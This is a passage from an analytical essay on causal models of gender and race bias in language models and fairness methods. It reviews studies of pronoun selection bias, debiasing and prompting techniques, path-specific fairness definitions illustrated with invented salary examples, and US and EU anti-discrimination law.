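Selection matters most when a sentence gives no clue to the right pronoun. In "The doctor told the woman that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the answer is *she*. In "The doctor told the patient that ___ would be on vacation next week", nothing reveals the doctor's gender. McMilin calls tasks like the second one unspecified and suggests that models use selection effects as a last resort to solve them.

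A small simulation shows how this could work. Let G stand for gender and W for something unrelated to it, such as the date. X is the text and Y the pronoun, all treated as ordinary numbers:

X = W + γG + noise

Y = γX + G + noise

An example enters the dataset only if W + G + noise exceeds 20, where G has a standard deviation of 10, W of 5 and each noise term of 1. If γ = 1, the text carries information about gender, and selection only lowers the correlation between X and Y from about 0.97 to 0.85. If γ = 0, the text carries no information about gender. X and Y are then uncorrelated in the population, but these settings imply a correlation of about −0.66 in the selected data.

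More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. McMilin cites a proof by Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl that one can recover the population's relation between X and Y from selected data alone only if selection is independent of Y for a given X. That condition fails here because gender, which the text does not show, affects both selection and the pronoun. Correcting the model would require outside information, such as the mention rates in the surgeon example.

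McMilin therefore tries to detect unspecified sentences instead of correcting the answers. The method runs each sentence twice, with an early date and then with a late one, and flags the sentence as unspecified if the probability of a gendered pronoun changes by more than half a percentage point. On 480 sentences about 60 occupations, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 85% with one version of GPT-3.5, 62% with GPT-4 and 70% with GPT-4 Turbo. Guessing would score 50%. On simpler sentences about one person, the scores were 96%, 64% and 86%, respectively.

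The detector works only on models that have the fault it warns about, a link between dates and gender. A model without this link would never trigger it, even on a sentence that left gender completely open. The link was not noticeably weaker in larger models, across a thousandfold range of sizes. Training after the initial stage changed it more than size did.

A warning that the text does not specify gender is often more useful than a corrected guess. McMilin's follow-up, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022), points out that translating from languages without gender often requires a prediction the text does not support. For example, the Turkish "o bir doktor" does not indicate the doctor's gender, and a translator that recognised this could offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

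### An imaginary corpus without stereotypes

*Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies the selection account to occupations, which McMilin avoided because their links with gender are partly real. It treats the training data as a selection from an "imaginary" corpus, ideally diverse and written without discrimination. It attributes occupational stereotypes to this selection rather than to a direct effect of gender on occupation or a common cause.

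This account compares the texts with an imagined population, whereas the surgeon example used a real one. Suppose 90% of a country's nurses are women and writers mention all nurses equally often. We can still describe the texts as a selection from an ideal corpus in which half of the nurses are men, with writers keeping 90% of the passages about female nurses and 10% of those about male nurses. Selection of this kind can reproduce any association if the ideal corpus contains every combination of gender and occupation, so no data could refute the account. The "selection" also includes schooling, hiring and everything else that separates the actual world from the ideal one. The ideal corpus is better understood as a goal than as a causal explanation.

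Li and colleagues use their graph to derive instructions for prompts. In the graph, a model's decision depends on two internal inputs: facts that do not mention gender, and text that does. Their three strategies try to make these inputs independent of gender:

1. Ask a version of the question without gender, then include the answer when asking the original question. For example, which is more likely in real life, that the driver had an accident on the way or that the teacher did?
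2. Tell the model to assume that women and men are equally common in both occupations.
3. Tell the model not to use gender.

They prove that if the strategies fully succeed, the decision is independent of gender. But the proof only requires each input to be independent of gender on its own, when it needs the inputs to be jointly independent of gender. Suppose one input is a coin toss, and the other is "match" if the person is a woman and the coin lands heads, or a man and it lands tails, and "no match" otherwise. Neither input reveals gender alone, but together they do. The theorem also cannot show that a model will follow the instructions, so the case for the strategies rests on experiments.

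The main experiment used WinoBias sentences that require some knowledge of the world. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on stereotyped sentences than on reversed ones.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 43.3 | 18.9 |
| Assume equal numbers | 28.8 | 18.3 |
| Question without gender first | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| Both | 11.9 | 2.2 |

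Telling GPT-4 to assume equal numbers of men and women, the instruction that most directly targets selection in the training data, had almost no effect by itself. Most of the improvement came from having the model first answer the question with gender removed. This can be explained without a causal graph, because a model that has already identified who had the accident can rely less on a stereotype.

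The combined prompt also reduced the gap in Claude 2 from 24.6 to 1.1 points, but partly by lowering accuracy on stereotyped sentences from 92.1% to 75.2%. The model had relied on the stereotype for many of its right answers. Accuracy on reversed sentences rose from 67.6% to 74.1%. When the prompt only told Claude 2 not to use gender, the gap was 27.8 points, larger than with no instruction.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on BBQ, a set of questions about nine social characteristics, using passages that contained enough information to answer. Combining the first and third strategies raised accuracy from 74.2% to 97.7% on questions about religion and from 68.4% to 97.6% on those about social and economic status. All these models are from 2023 or 2024, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to current models.

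### Training data as a confounder

Debiasing often damages a language model. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) tested five methods and found that they tended to make models worse at predicting text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, offer a causal explanation. Their graph has two routes from the training data to the predicted gender:

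- training data → word embeddings → predicted gender
- training data → later layers → predicted gender

The training data confound the relation between embeddings and prediction. Let x and k be the current embeddings and later layers, x₀ and k₀ their correct versions, and Y(x, k) the probability of *he* rather than *she*. Liu and colleagues split the total bias into two parts:

Y(x, k) − Y(x₀, k₀) = [Y(x, k) − Y(x₀, k)] + [Y(x₀, k) − Y(x₀, k₀)]

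The first part comes from faulty embeddings and the second from faulty later layers. They argue that correcting the embeddings is harmless, and that earlier methods did damage by also changing the later layers.

The equation is true of any two components, since it only subtracts a term and adds it back, so it can't show whether changing embeddings damages them. Lu and colleagues had already found that their small model predicted text far worse after hard debiasing of its vectors, which is a counterexample to the claim that embeddings are safe to change.

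The method also doesn't separate the two parts in practice. Nobody knows the correct embeddings, so Liu and colleagues assume that the correct ones would make *he* and *she* equally likely for every gender-neutral occupation, even with the later layers unchanged. This assumption sets the second part to zero. The method, called DAMP, then adjusts the occupation words' embeddings until the pronouns are about equally likely, with a penalty for large changes to the embeddings. The embeddings therefore have to compensate for any bias in the later layers. The only part of the method that still depends on the graph is the decision to leave those layers unchanged.

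That decision worked fairly well in three of four sizes of GPT-2. Perplexity rose from 25.2 to 26.3 in the small model and by less than 0.2 in the two largest, but it nearly doubled in the medium model, from 18.5 to 36.9. The share of test items on which the model preferred the stereotype moved closer to the neutral 50% in the same three models. In the medium model it fell from 53.7% to 46.3%, so the bias changed direction but stayed the same size. A light edit to a few embeddings can do little harm, but the causal account gives no way to predict when it will do more.

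Front-door prompting also treats a model's training as a source of hidden confounding between question and answer. It uses a standard technique for estimating an effect despite a hidden confounder. The technique works if a mediator carries the whole effect and the confounder does not directly influence the mediator. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's written reasoning as the mediator, but the second condition is doubtful because training shapes the reasoning as well as the answer. *Causal Prompting* reports results on seven general language datasets, and *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the accuracy of answers in mathematics, common sense, multi-step questions and fact-checking. The "bias" in these papers is not social, so better scores on these tests are not evidence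 of less gender bias.

### Stability as a test of relevance

Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Causal-Debias*, use "spurious" to mean irrelevant. They observed that stereotypes return when someone trains a debiased model further for a particular task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their method removes the stereotypes during that training.

In their graph, each sentence X contains causal features C, which determine the right label Y, and non-causal features N, which do not. The two kinds of feature can be associated, so N may help to predict Y even though it does not affect it. Which words belong to C depends on the task. For film reviews, adjectives such as *good* might be causal and pronouns non-causal, whereas for deciding whom a pronoun refers to, the pronoun is causal. The model should use C in such a way that

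Y ⫫ N | C

In words, once the causal features are known, the non-causal ones carry no further information about the label.

To find such features, Zhou and colleagues use invariant risk minimisation, a training method that favours relations that hold across several sets of data. Suppose that 90% of reviews containing *brilliant* are positive on each of two websites, while 70% of reviews mentioning an actress are positive on one site and 40% on the other. The method would rely on *brilliant* and ignore the actress. Causal-Debias creates its own varied data in three steps:

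1. Collect the task's sentences that contain gendered words or words such as *nurse*, and add copies with the gendered words swapped.
2. Search outside texts for sentences with similar meanings and add those.
3. Train the model on the task with an added penalty for relations that change between demographic groups.

Zhou and colleagues tested BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa on three tasks, including one on film reviews. They report that training made stereotypes much weaker with little loss of accuracy. *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to models that generate text. It uses differences in stability to find pairs of examples that reveal a bias, then steers the model away from it through the prompt.

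Stability is easier to test than causation, but the result depends on which changes the researcher makes. Most nurses have been women in many countries and decades, so a method that compared ordinary texts from those places and times might find the link between *nurse* and *she* stable and keep it. Causal-Debias finds gender unstable because it swaps the gendered words and expects the label to stay the same, as counterfactual data augmentation does. Zhou and colleagues decided before training that gender was irrelevant to the task, and they write that they "assume" stereotypical associations to be non-causal.

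### Does the task need gender?

The link between nursing and women in text does not fit the confounding or selection meanings of "spurious" well. Schooling, hiring and other people's expectations steer women towards nursing, so they are mediators on a path from sex to occupation, not confounders. Selection has some effect, for example when writers mention a nurse's gender only if the nurse is a man. But Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that the associations they measured closely match employment statistics, which would be surprising if the links came mostly from selection in who gets written about. People who call the link spurious are therefore often judging that it should not matter for the task.

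It can be reasonable to call an association spurious even when it is informative. If 90% of nurses are women, a translator that always uses "she" for a nurse when the Turkish sentence gives no gender will be right nine times out of ten, while a coin toss will be right only half the time. One can still object that every error misgenders a male nurse, or that a translator should not add a gender the original leaves out, and neither objection depends on the association being false.

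Defenders of these methods can reply that relevance is not just a matter of opinion, because one can state what is relevant to a given task and test it. Li and colleagues did something close to this with WinoBias. They took 571 sentences for which at least two models had wrongly answered a question that left out gender, and asked five people about each. They removed 60 sentences, including "The construction worker stared at the teacher because [who] was angry", because at least three of the five people disagreed with the official answer or found both readings equally likely. When people agree on the answer without seeing the pronoun, nobody needs a stereotype to reach it, and a model that changes its answer when the pronoun changes is making a mistake.

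The method of Okanović and colleagues lets the user choose which effects of sex to remove, so relevance can be stated even when no single answer is correct. For example, a user can accept effects on salary through education but rule out an effect through employment that bypasses education. Others may object to this choice, but it is explicit, so researchers can compare the method's results with it, including on artificial data whose true causes they know.

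This reply works well for pronouns, because the situation described in the sentence determines the answer regardless of any stereotype, but less well if the recorded answers are themselves in dispute. Suppose a program learns to predict which applicants a company's managers hired, and the managers penalised women. Sex would then improve the predictions even after accounting for every qualification, so it would count as relevant under a test of whether Y ⫫ N | C. To exclude it, the company would have to argue that the managers should have ignored sex, which no measure of predictive accuracy can establish.

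## Which paths from sex or race to an outcome are unfair

An employer who agrees that sex should not affect pay still has to decide whether pay may depend on degrees, working hours and other things that sex has influenced. Researchers on causal fairness give three main answers. Under the direct-only view, the employer treats women unfairly only by responding to their sex itself. Under counterfactual fairness, every path from sex to the outcome is unfair. Under the permitted-path view, only the paths that someone has judged unfair are ruled out.

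### One pay gap, three corrections

In an invented workforce, a person's salary in thousands is

salary = 50 − 4X + 10W

X is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and W is 1 for someone with a degree. Half of the men and 30% of the women have a degree. Men earn 50 + 10 × 0.5 = 55 on average and women earn 46 + 10 × 0.3 = 49, so the gap between women and men is 49 − 55 = −6. Of this, −4 is direct and 10 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −2 is through education.

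The direct-only view removes the 4 that comes from the direct effect of sex on salary and leaves the 2 that comes through education. Counterfactual fairness removes all 6. The permitted-path view removes only the 4 if the path through education is acceptable, and all 6 otherwise.

The two views give different results once the graph has another mediator. Suppose the women work three fewer hours a week than the men on average, each weekly hour adds 1 to the salary, and education does not affect hours. The −4 then consists of −3 through hours and −1 that is still direct.

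| View | Removed | Gap left | Removed, with hours in the graph | Gap left, with hours in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-only | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Only education permitted | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Salaries are the same in both graphs, and the only difference is that the analyst has recorded one more variable. If only the direct path from sex to salary counts as unfair, recording that variable cuts what the employer owes women by three quarters.

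### The case for the direct path alone

The direct-only view rests on the attractive idea that employers are responsible for how they react to an applicant's sex, but not for what schools and families did earlier. Pearl takes this position on hiring disputes. The view also fits the experiments in which researchers send out identical résumés under different names, and it requires no theory of how sex affects schooling.

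*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) traces the idea to a 1996 US appeals court opinion. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Making the same comparison for a woman's sex gives the direct effect of sex.

Counting only direct effects as unfair would miss an employer who uses a mediator to do what he may not do openly. The Duke Power Company in North Carolina required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs. Far fewer Black than white residents had one, and the company could not show that the work required it. In a graph with the path race → diploma → job, the direct effect of race could be zero, but the US Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

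The view also depends heavily on which variables the analyst recorded. Nabi and Shpitser studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, with data from Broward County, Florida. The tool does not use race. They approximated the tool using prior convictions, age and sex, and estimated that a white defendant's odds of a high-risk prediction would have been 2.1 times higher if he had been Black. They called the tool's model "severely discriminatory".

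But COMPAS also uses information on family history and social status, which the data did not fully cover. Any influence of race through those inputs counts as direct in the causal graph. That influence may well be unfair, but it is not evidence that COMPAS responds to race itself.

### The case against every path

Kusner and colleagues defend counterfactual fairness with cases where accurate data reflect an unfair world. Suppose a prejudiced employer rejects a qualified applicant because of race, and the applicant then has no income and defaults on a loan. Race affected the default only through employment. On the direct-only view, a lender who predicts defaults from employment does nothing wrong. Under counterfactual fairness, the prediction is unfair because the borrower might have had a job and repaid the loan if they had been of another race.

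In their other example, a city uses arrest records to decide where to send police. Segregated housing put people of different races in different neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, even if their residents break the law no more often. Here too, the path from race to arrest runs entirely through a mediator, the neighbourhood.

An analyst who removes every path doesn't have to judge each one, but must still decide who should receive the correction, because the data determine only its average size. In the invented workforce, suppose that every woman with a degree would also have had one if she had been a man. Then 20 of every 70 women without a degree would have had one as men, and each of those 20 has lost 10 thousand. Nobody can tell which women they are. Paying every woman without a degree the average loss, about 2.9 thousand, closes the education part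 of the gap. Paying every woman 2 thousand also closes it, but this compensates women who already have a degree.

*SPARC* (2024) points out that some diseases occur mainly in one sex, so the effect of sex on their diagnosis is meaningful rather than biased. For example, a program that estimates a man's risk of prostate cancer should not give the same answer it would give if he were a woman.

Berkeley is a harder case. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) hold that the effect of sex through the choice of department was not unfair, so a definition that classes it as unfair is too strict. Kusner and colleagues largely concede this in a supplement to their paper. They judge the higher rejection rate of women acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of course, and they offer a version of their definition that covers only the paths considered unfair. Bickel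 and his colleagues would have qualified the claim that women chose freely, because they blamed upbringing and schooling for those choices.

### Choosing the paths

Nabi and Shpitser argue that which paths count as discrimination depends on the situation. In their example, a construction firm considers how many children applicants have and how they score on a strength test, and sex affects both. They think the firm should not penalise women for having children but may require strength. For an accounting job, the strength test would be unfair too, although the causal graph would be the same.

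They extend the idea to two political disputes. They suggest that the "wage gap" should mean the effect of sex on salary along "inappropriate paths". In the invented workforce with hours in the graph, the gap could then be 1, 4 or 6 thousand, depending on which paths the speaker considers inappropriate. They describe affirmative action as a decision to strengthen the effect of race along chosen paths, for example by requiring that effect to exceed some minimum.

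Under Chiappa and Gillam's definition of this view, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's sex been different along the unfair paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes how to calculate the counterfactual decision by going through the variables in causal order, using the changed sex along the unfair paths and the person's actual sex everywhere else. The definition becomes counterfactual fairness if every path is considered unfair, and the direct-only view if only the direct arrow is.

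In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the effects on its arrows, and the effects of separate paths add up. If hours and the direct arrow are unfair, the unfair effect of being a woman is

−1 + (−3 × 1) = −4

Suppose Anna has a degree and works five hours a week less than full time, and men in this workforce work full time on average. The equation gives her 50 − 1 + 10 − 5 = 54. There are two ways to remove the unfair effect from this prediction.

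Nabi and Shpitser fit a model in which the unfair effect is close to zero. They ignore Anna's recorded hours, which already contain the unfair influence, and average over the hours she might have had. They consider this loss of information unavoidable, but Chiappa and Gillam disagree. Three of Anna's five missing hours are the average effect of being a woman, and the other two are specific to her. Their method corrects −5 to −2 and drops the direct penalty, which gives 50 + 10 − 2 = 58. This is 4 more than before, and it still reflects that Anna works less than most people.

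Their method can keep individual information this way only if the equations are right, because nothing in Anna's record separates the three hours from the two.

Removing unfair effects lowers accuracy more in some cases than in others. Nabi and Shpitser predicted which defendants in Broward County would reoffend and treated only the direct effect of race as unfair. Removing that effect lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out of the model lowered it to 64.0%. They also used US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, and treated the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. In the uncorrected model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been about three times higher if she had been a man and had the marital status she would have had as a man. Removing this effect lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%. Leaving sex out of the model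 did not lower accuracy, but it did not remove the effect through marital status.

These estimates need caution because, according to *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022), neither the census experiment nor Chiappa's experiment on the same records meets the conditions that would guarantee that the path effects can be determined from the data.

The permitted-path view also has a problem, because a path can seem acceptable even when its earlier causes are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser assumed, for illustration, that a court may fairly use prior convictions even if race influences them. But if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, as in the city that relied on arrest records, some of those convictions reflect where the police were, and permitting the path lets that influence affect the court's decision.

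### Which white Greg?

Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) extends the objection. Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school, applies for a job. To decide whether the employer treated him fairly, we need to compare him with a white counterpart, Greg. Greg might have a 3.7 from the same school, or a 3.9 if we adjust for the average gap between Black and white students there. Or he might attend the mostly white school nearby and have a 3.82, adjusted for the national gap. Each adjustment uses a real statistic, so the facts alone don't determine which Greg is the right comparison.

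The essay concludes that how we judge paths depends on how we judge outcomes. We say we chose the right paths if they lead to a result we find just, and otherwise we choose different ones. The essay therefore asks what the causal reasoning contributes.

The point about Greg seems right, and it also applies to Anna's three hours. The charge of circularity is less damaging, because people often revise a principle when it gives a bad result in one case, and the principle can still guide them in the next. Path analysis also helps identify where to remedy a gap, which a judgement about outcomes can't do alone. Two people may agree that a gap of 6 thousand is unjust. But if 4 thousand comes from the pay scale and 2 thousand from access to degrees, the employer can fix the first part by changing the pay scale, while most of the remedy for the second lies elsewhere.

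### Splitting a gap into three parts

A group difference can also contain a part that no path from sex produces. To separate it, researchers move from the men's average to the women's in steps and change one thing at a time. In the original workforce, without hours in the graph, the steps are:

1. Men as they are earn 55.
2. Men with their own education but the women's pay scale would earn 51. The change of −4 is the direct effect.
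3. Men with the women's pay scale and the education they would have had as women would earn 49. The change of −2 is the indirect effect.
4. Women as they are earn 49. The change of 0 is the spurious effect.

Let x₀ stand for men and x₁ for women, and let Y(x₁, W(x₀)) be the salary of a person paid as a woman but with the education they would have had as a man. Then

direct = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀] − E[Y | x₀]

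indirect = E[Y(x₁, W(x₁)) | x₀] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀]

spurious = E[Y | x₁] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₁)) | x₀]

The spurious effect is the difference that would remain if the men became women in every respect that sex influences. Suppose the firm began hiring women only recently, so that they are on average three years younger than the men, and each year of age adds 0.5 to the salary. The spurious effect, which is the last step, is then −1.5, and the whole gap is −7.5. None of the three views counts the −1.5 as a forbidden effect of sex, although a woman at the firm might reasonably object to it.

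The three parts always add up to the total because each step starts where the last one stopped, but their sizes depend on the order of the steps. At Berkeley, the direct effect of being a woman was a gain of 7 points when measured across the departments that men chose, but almost nothing across those that women chose.

### Comparing a language model with a survey

*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the decomposition to models that write about people. An ordinary prediction program supplies one equation, such as the one for salary, and applies it to people from real data. A language model asked for a story about someone can also supply the person's education, income, age and race. Each of these may depend on the others differently in the model than in the population.

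The method therefore replaces the population's mechanisms with the model's in stages:

1. Take real people's race, age, sex, education and income from a survey, and ask the model only for the outcome, such as whether they use marijuana.
2. Take only race, age and sex from the survey, and have the model supply education, income and the outcome.
3. Have the model supply everything.

At each stage the model writes short stories, a second language model extracts the facts from them, and Plečko estimates the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Plečko then compares the estimates with the survey to find the stage at which an effect changes.

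The study covered ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three US surveys from 2023, with 8,192 people from each. The outcomes were monthly marijuana use, a diabetes diagnosis, and a salary below $50,000. The study compared white people with a combined group of Black and Hispanic people on the first two outcomes, and men with women on the third.

The table gives the effects for the two models that stood out, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean the outcome is more common in the minority group. Each total is the sum of the three effects.

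| Effect | Marijuana, survey | Marijuana, Gemma 3 27B | Diabetes, survey | Diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +4.3 ± 2.9 | +5.7 ± 2.0 | −1.8 ± 1.6 |
| Indirect | +0.2 ± 0.7 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | +2.7 ± 1.3 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious | +1.8 ± 1.0 | +6.7 ± 3.2 | −5.2 ± 1.3 | −1.6 ± 3.3 |
| Total | −1.8 | +10.6 | +3.2 | −9.7 |

The Gemma figures come from the second stage. In the survey, minority respondents used marijuana less than white respondents of the same age, sex, education and income, but in Gemma's stories they used it more. The spurious effect also grew. Since race, age and sex came from the survey, marijuana use must be more strongly associated with age or sex in Gemma's stories than in the survey.

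The Qwen figures come from the third stage. Minority respondents in the survey had a higher risk of diabetes, both directly and through education, income, weight and exercise. Both effects were reversed in Qwen's stories.

Each model has 27 effects across all stages and surveys. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of them were larger than in the survey and 7% to 44% had the opposite sign. Plečko describes these percentages as shares of the effects that disadvantage the protected group, but they match counts out of all 27, some of which favour the group. The reversals also include cases where neither effect differs reliably from zero, such as Gemma's indirect effect of −0.4 compared with the survey's +0.2.

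### An effect, or a departure from reality?

The comparison uses "bias" in two ways that can conflict. If bias means an effect of race on the outcome, the right value is zero, and the survey's −3.8 is almost as biased as Gemma's +4.3. If it means a departure from the population, the right value is −3.8, and Gemma is off by 8.1 points.

Departure from the population is the better measure when the task is to describe the world. A model that helps a health service plan diabetes screening should reproduce the higher risk among minority patients, because a direct effect of zero would leave some of them without care. But an accurate model can be unfair when it informs a decision about a person. For example, a model that advises women in the invented workforce on what salary to ask for could match the population exactly by telling them to ask for 4 thousand less than equally educated men.

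The direct effect on marijuana in Gemma is a fault by either standard, because it is not zero and it has the wrong sign. The two standards lead to different judgments only when the real world contains an effect that we would not want a model to repeat, which is where most disputes about occupations and pay arise.

The survey also measures drug use and diabetes imperfectly. People may under-report drug use, and a diabetes diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, so a group with less access to care can look healthier than it is. The −3.8 is a direct effect only relative to the graph, because it includes the effects of any other differences between the groups, such as living in a state where marijuana is legal.

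### Building the choice into generated text

Causally Fair Generation, the method of Okanović and colleagues for writing stories about fictional people, turns the permitted-path view into a working program. It runs around a language model in five steps:

1. A classifier decides whether a request raises a fairness question. A language model then lists the variables that the request supplies, such as sex and age, and those it asks for, such as education, employment and salary.
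2. The program estimates from survey data how these variables depend on one another.
3. It takes a causal graph from a stored collection or asks a language model to propose one.
4. For each variable, the user chooses whether to remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and names any exemptions. The program changes the population data to match.
5. The program draws one complete set of values from the changed data and puts them in the prompt as fixed facts. The language model writes the story, and the program asks again if any of the values are missing.

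The term for these exemptions, business necessity, comes from law. A path remains if it passes through at least one exempted variable. If the user exempts education, sex → education → salary and sex → education → employment → salary remain, while sex → salary and sex → employment → salary are removed. A user who wants to exempt employment should also exempt education, because sex affects education and education affects employment. Otherwise the data may not be enough to determine the effect that must be removed, and the program then needs a stronger assumption.

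That assumption is about ranks. To remove the effect of sex on salary, the program keeps each woman's rank but takes her new salary from the distribution of men's salaries. If she earns more than 70% of women with her age, education and employment, she gets the salary that exceeds those of 70% of comparable men.

Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four open models on the same three surveys and on an artificial population whose true effects they knew. When they allowed no exemptions and removed all three effects, the average gap between groups fell from 6.6 to 0.5 percentage points for final outcomes such as diabetes, and from 8.7 to 0.6 for intermediate outcomes such as income.

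The program also reproduces a population well when the user removes nothing. Its average error in the gap for final outcomes was 0.5 to 0.7 points, depending on the model. When the researchers instead gave the model the survey's probabilities and let it choose the values, the error ranged from 1.7 to 12.4 points, so putting the probabilities in the prompt evidently does not ensure that the model's stories follow them.

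The method handled exemptions less well. In the artificial population, women were 9.3 percentage points more likely than men to earn less than $50,000. When the researchers exempted education and removed all other effects, the gap fell to 4.2 points, which is plausible for the part that runs through education. But when they removed only the indirect effects, with the same exemption, the indirect effect rose from 7.0 to 7.3 points. It should have fallen, because the path through employment that bypasses education was not exempt. A rough calculation from the population's equations suggests that this path carries a quarter to a third of the indirect effect. Okanović and colleagues interpret the remaining effect as the exempted part and note that their totals can't separate it from effects the method failed to remove.

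The method needs representative population data and a correct graph. It also treats background variables such as age and region as one block, so a user cannot keep the influence of one and remove that of another. If a user includes a real woman's education in a request, that education may already reflect the effect the user wants to remove. Okanović and colleagues suggest overwriting it, which makes sense for a fictional character but not for a real applicant.

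The method does not change the language model. Okanović and colleagues count this as a strength, because the method works with commercial models whose internals are closed. Four quite different models gave nearly identical results because a separate program drew the values in the prompt. The extracted facts matched those values in 98.7% to almost 100% of cases, so the experiment mostly measures the fairness of that program. Without the program, the same model still produces its old associations. Even with it, the model generates the character's hobbies, manner and ambitions, and Okanović and colleagues warn that the stories may contain stereotypes.

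### Treatment, impact and business necessity

US employment law contains something like both the direct-only view and the permitted-path view. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race or sex, which roughly corresponds to the direct path. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that excludes more of one group than another, as Duke Power's diploma requirement did. Under the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, an employer can defend such a rule by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer can still lose if it refuses an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparate impact.

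An exemption is much easier to obtain in Causally Fair Generation, because the user only has to name a variable and nobody has to prove anything. The running example exempts education, which the Supreme Court refused to do for Duke Power.

Disparate impact also differs from an indirect effect of race, because it concerns the effect of the employer's rule. A worker who challenges a diploma requirement has to show that it disproportionately excludes Black applicants, but not why fewer of them have diplomas. A difference that is spurious in the decomposition can therefore count as disparate impact.

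The opinion that Nabi and Shpitser quote comes from one regional appeals court and carries little weight as precedent, so it does not settle which paths the law forbids. The Supreme Court explained but-for causation more authoritatively in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020): "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". For a woman in the invented workforce, this seems to mean changing her sex but not her degree, which isolates the direct effect of 4 thousand.

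But "one thing" can be ambiguous, so a but-for test, like a direct effect, requires deciding what stays the same. In this case, the Court had to decide whether firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination. If we change a gay man's sex and keep him gay, he becomes a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired, so sex seems to make no difference. If we instead keep his attraction to men, he becomes a straight woman and keeps the job. The Court compared him with the straight woman and ruled that the firing was sex discrimination.

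US law also limits the remedies. The 1991 amendments forbid employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. A program that adds points to women's test scores to cancel an unfair path would satisfy Chiappa and Gillam's definition but probably break this rule. The rule matters less for fictional stories, because no applicant gains or loses a job.

Federal enforcement has moved towards the direct-only view. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' complaints, moved to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the disparate-impact provision is still law, and workers can bring such cases themselves.

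The European Union's equality directives set a broader rule by prohibiting indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a criterion only by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

A 2023 EU directive on pay transparency applies a similar idea to salaries. It compares the pay of women and men within categories of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. A large employer with a gap of at least 5% in any category must justify the gap by objective criteria, correct it within six months, or review its pay with workers' representatives. The directive gave member states until June 2026 to pass national laws.

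In the original version of the invented workforce, women with degrees earn 56 thousand and men with degrees earn 60 thousand, a gap of 6.7%. Women without degrees earn 46 thousand and men without degrees earn 50 thousand, a gap of 8%. If graduates and non-graduates do different work, the employer has to explain both gaps. The employer does not have to explain the 2 thousand that women lose through education, because this rule covers only pay gaps within each category of work.

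## Whether sex and race can be separate causes in a graph

People who disagree about direct effects and permitted paths all draw sex or race as a separate variable, with arrows to the variables it influences, such as education, working hours and pay. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, a philosopher and a law professor, think it is a mistake to draw sex or race this way. On their view, many of the things the arrows point to are part of what it is to be a woman, or to be Black, in our society. It would then make little sense to ask whether an employer may permit the path from sex through education to pay, because education would be part of what sex is.

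### The argument in four steps

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, want to rescue causal models from this objection. They begin by setting it out as an argument:

1. An employer directly discriminates against someone by race only if the person's race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
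3. Race is a social construction, so its effects are not modular.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The first step is close to common sense. Experiments that swap names on job applications rely on it, and so does the Supreme Court's but-for test.

The second step relies on modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same. The change doesn't have to be feasible in practice. As Weinberger (2023) notes in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, no ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, but it is clear what that experiment would be. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that race is not a cause because nobody can manipulate it. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2018) treats such practical limits as irrelevant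 and objects instead that the change makes no sense even in imagination.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which needs a strong account of social construction. On a thin account, a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, although society made these traits important. On a thick account, race also consists of social facts, such as where people of a given appearance and ancestry tend to live, what work they do and how others treat them. A name or a degree is part of race only on the thick account.

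Mossé and colleagues respond to the objection that, on the thick account, a white student could become Black by enrolling at a historically Black university. They answer that a feature can belong to a category without being enough, on its own, to move anyone into it. They add that people who pass as members of another race, or whose race changes when they move to another country, are a problem for the thin account.

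### Catholics without Sunday Mass

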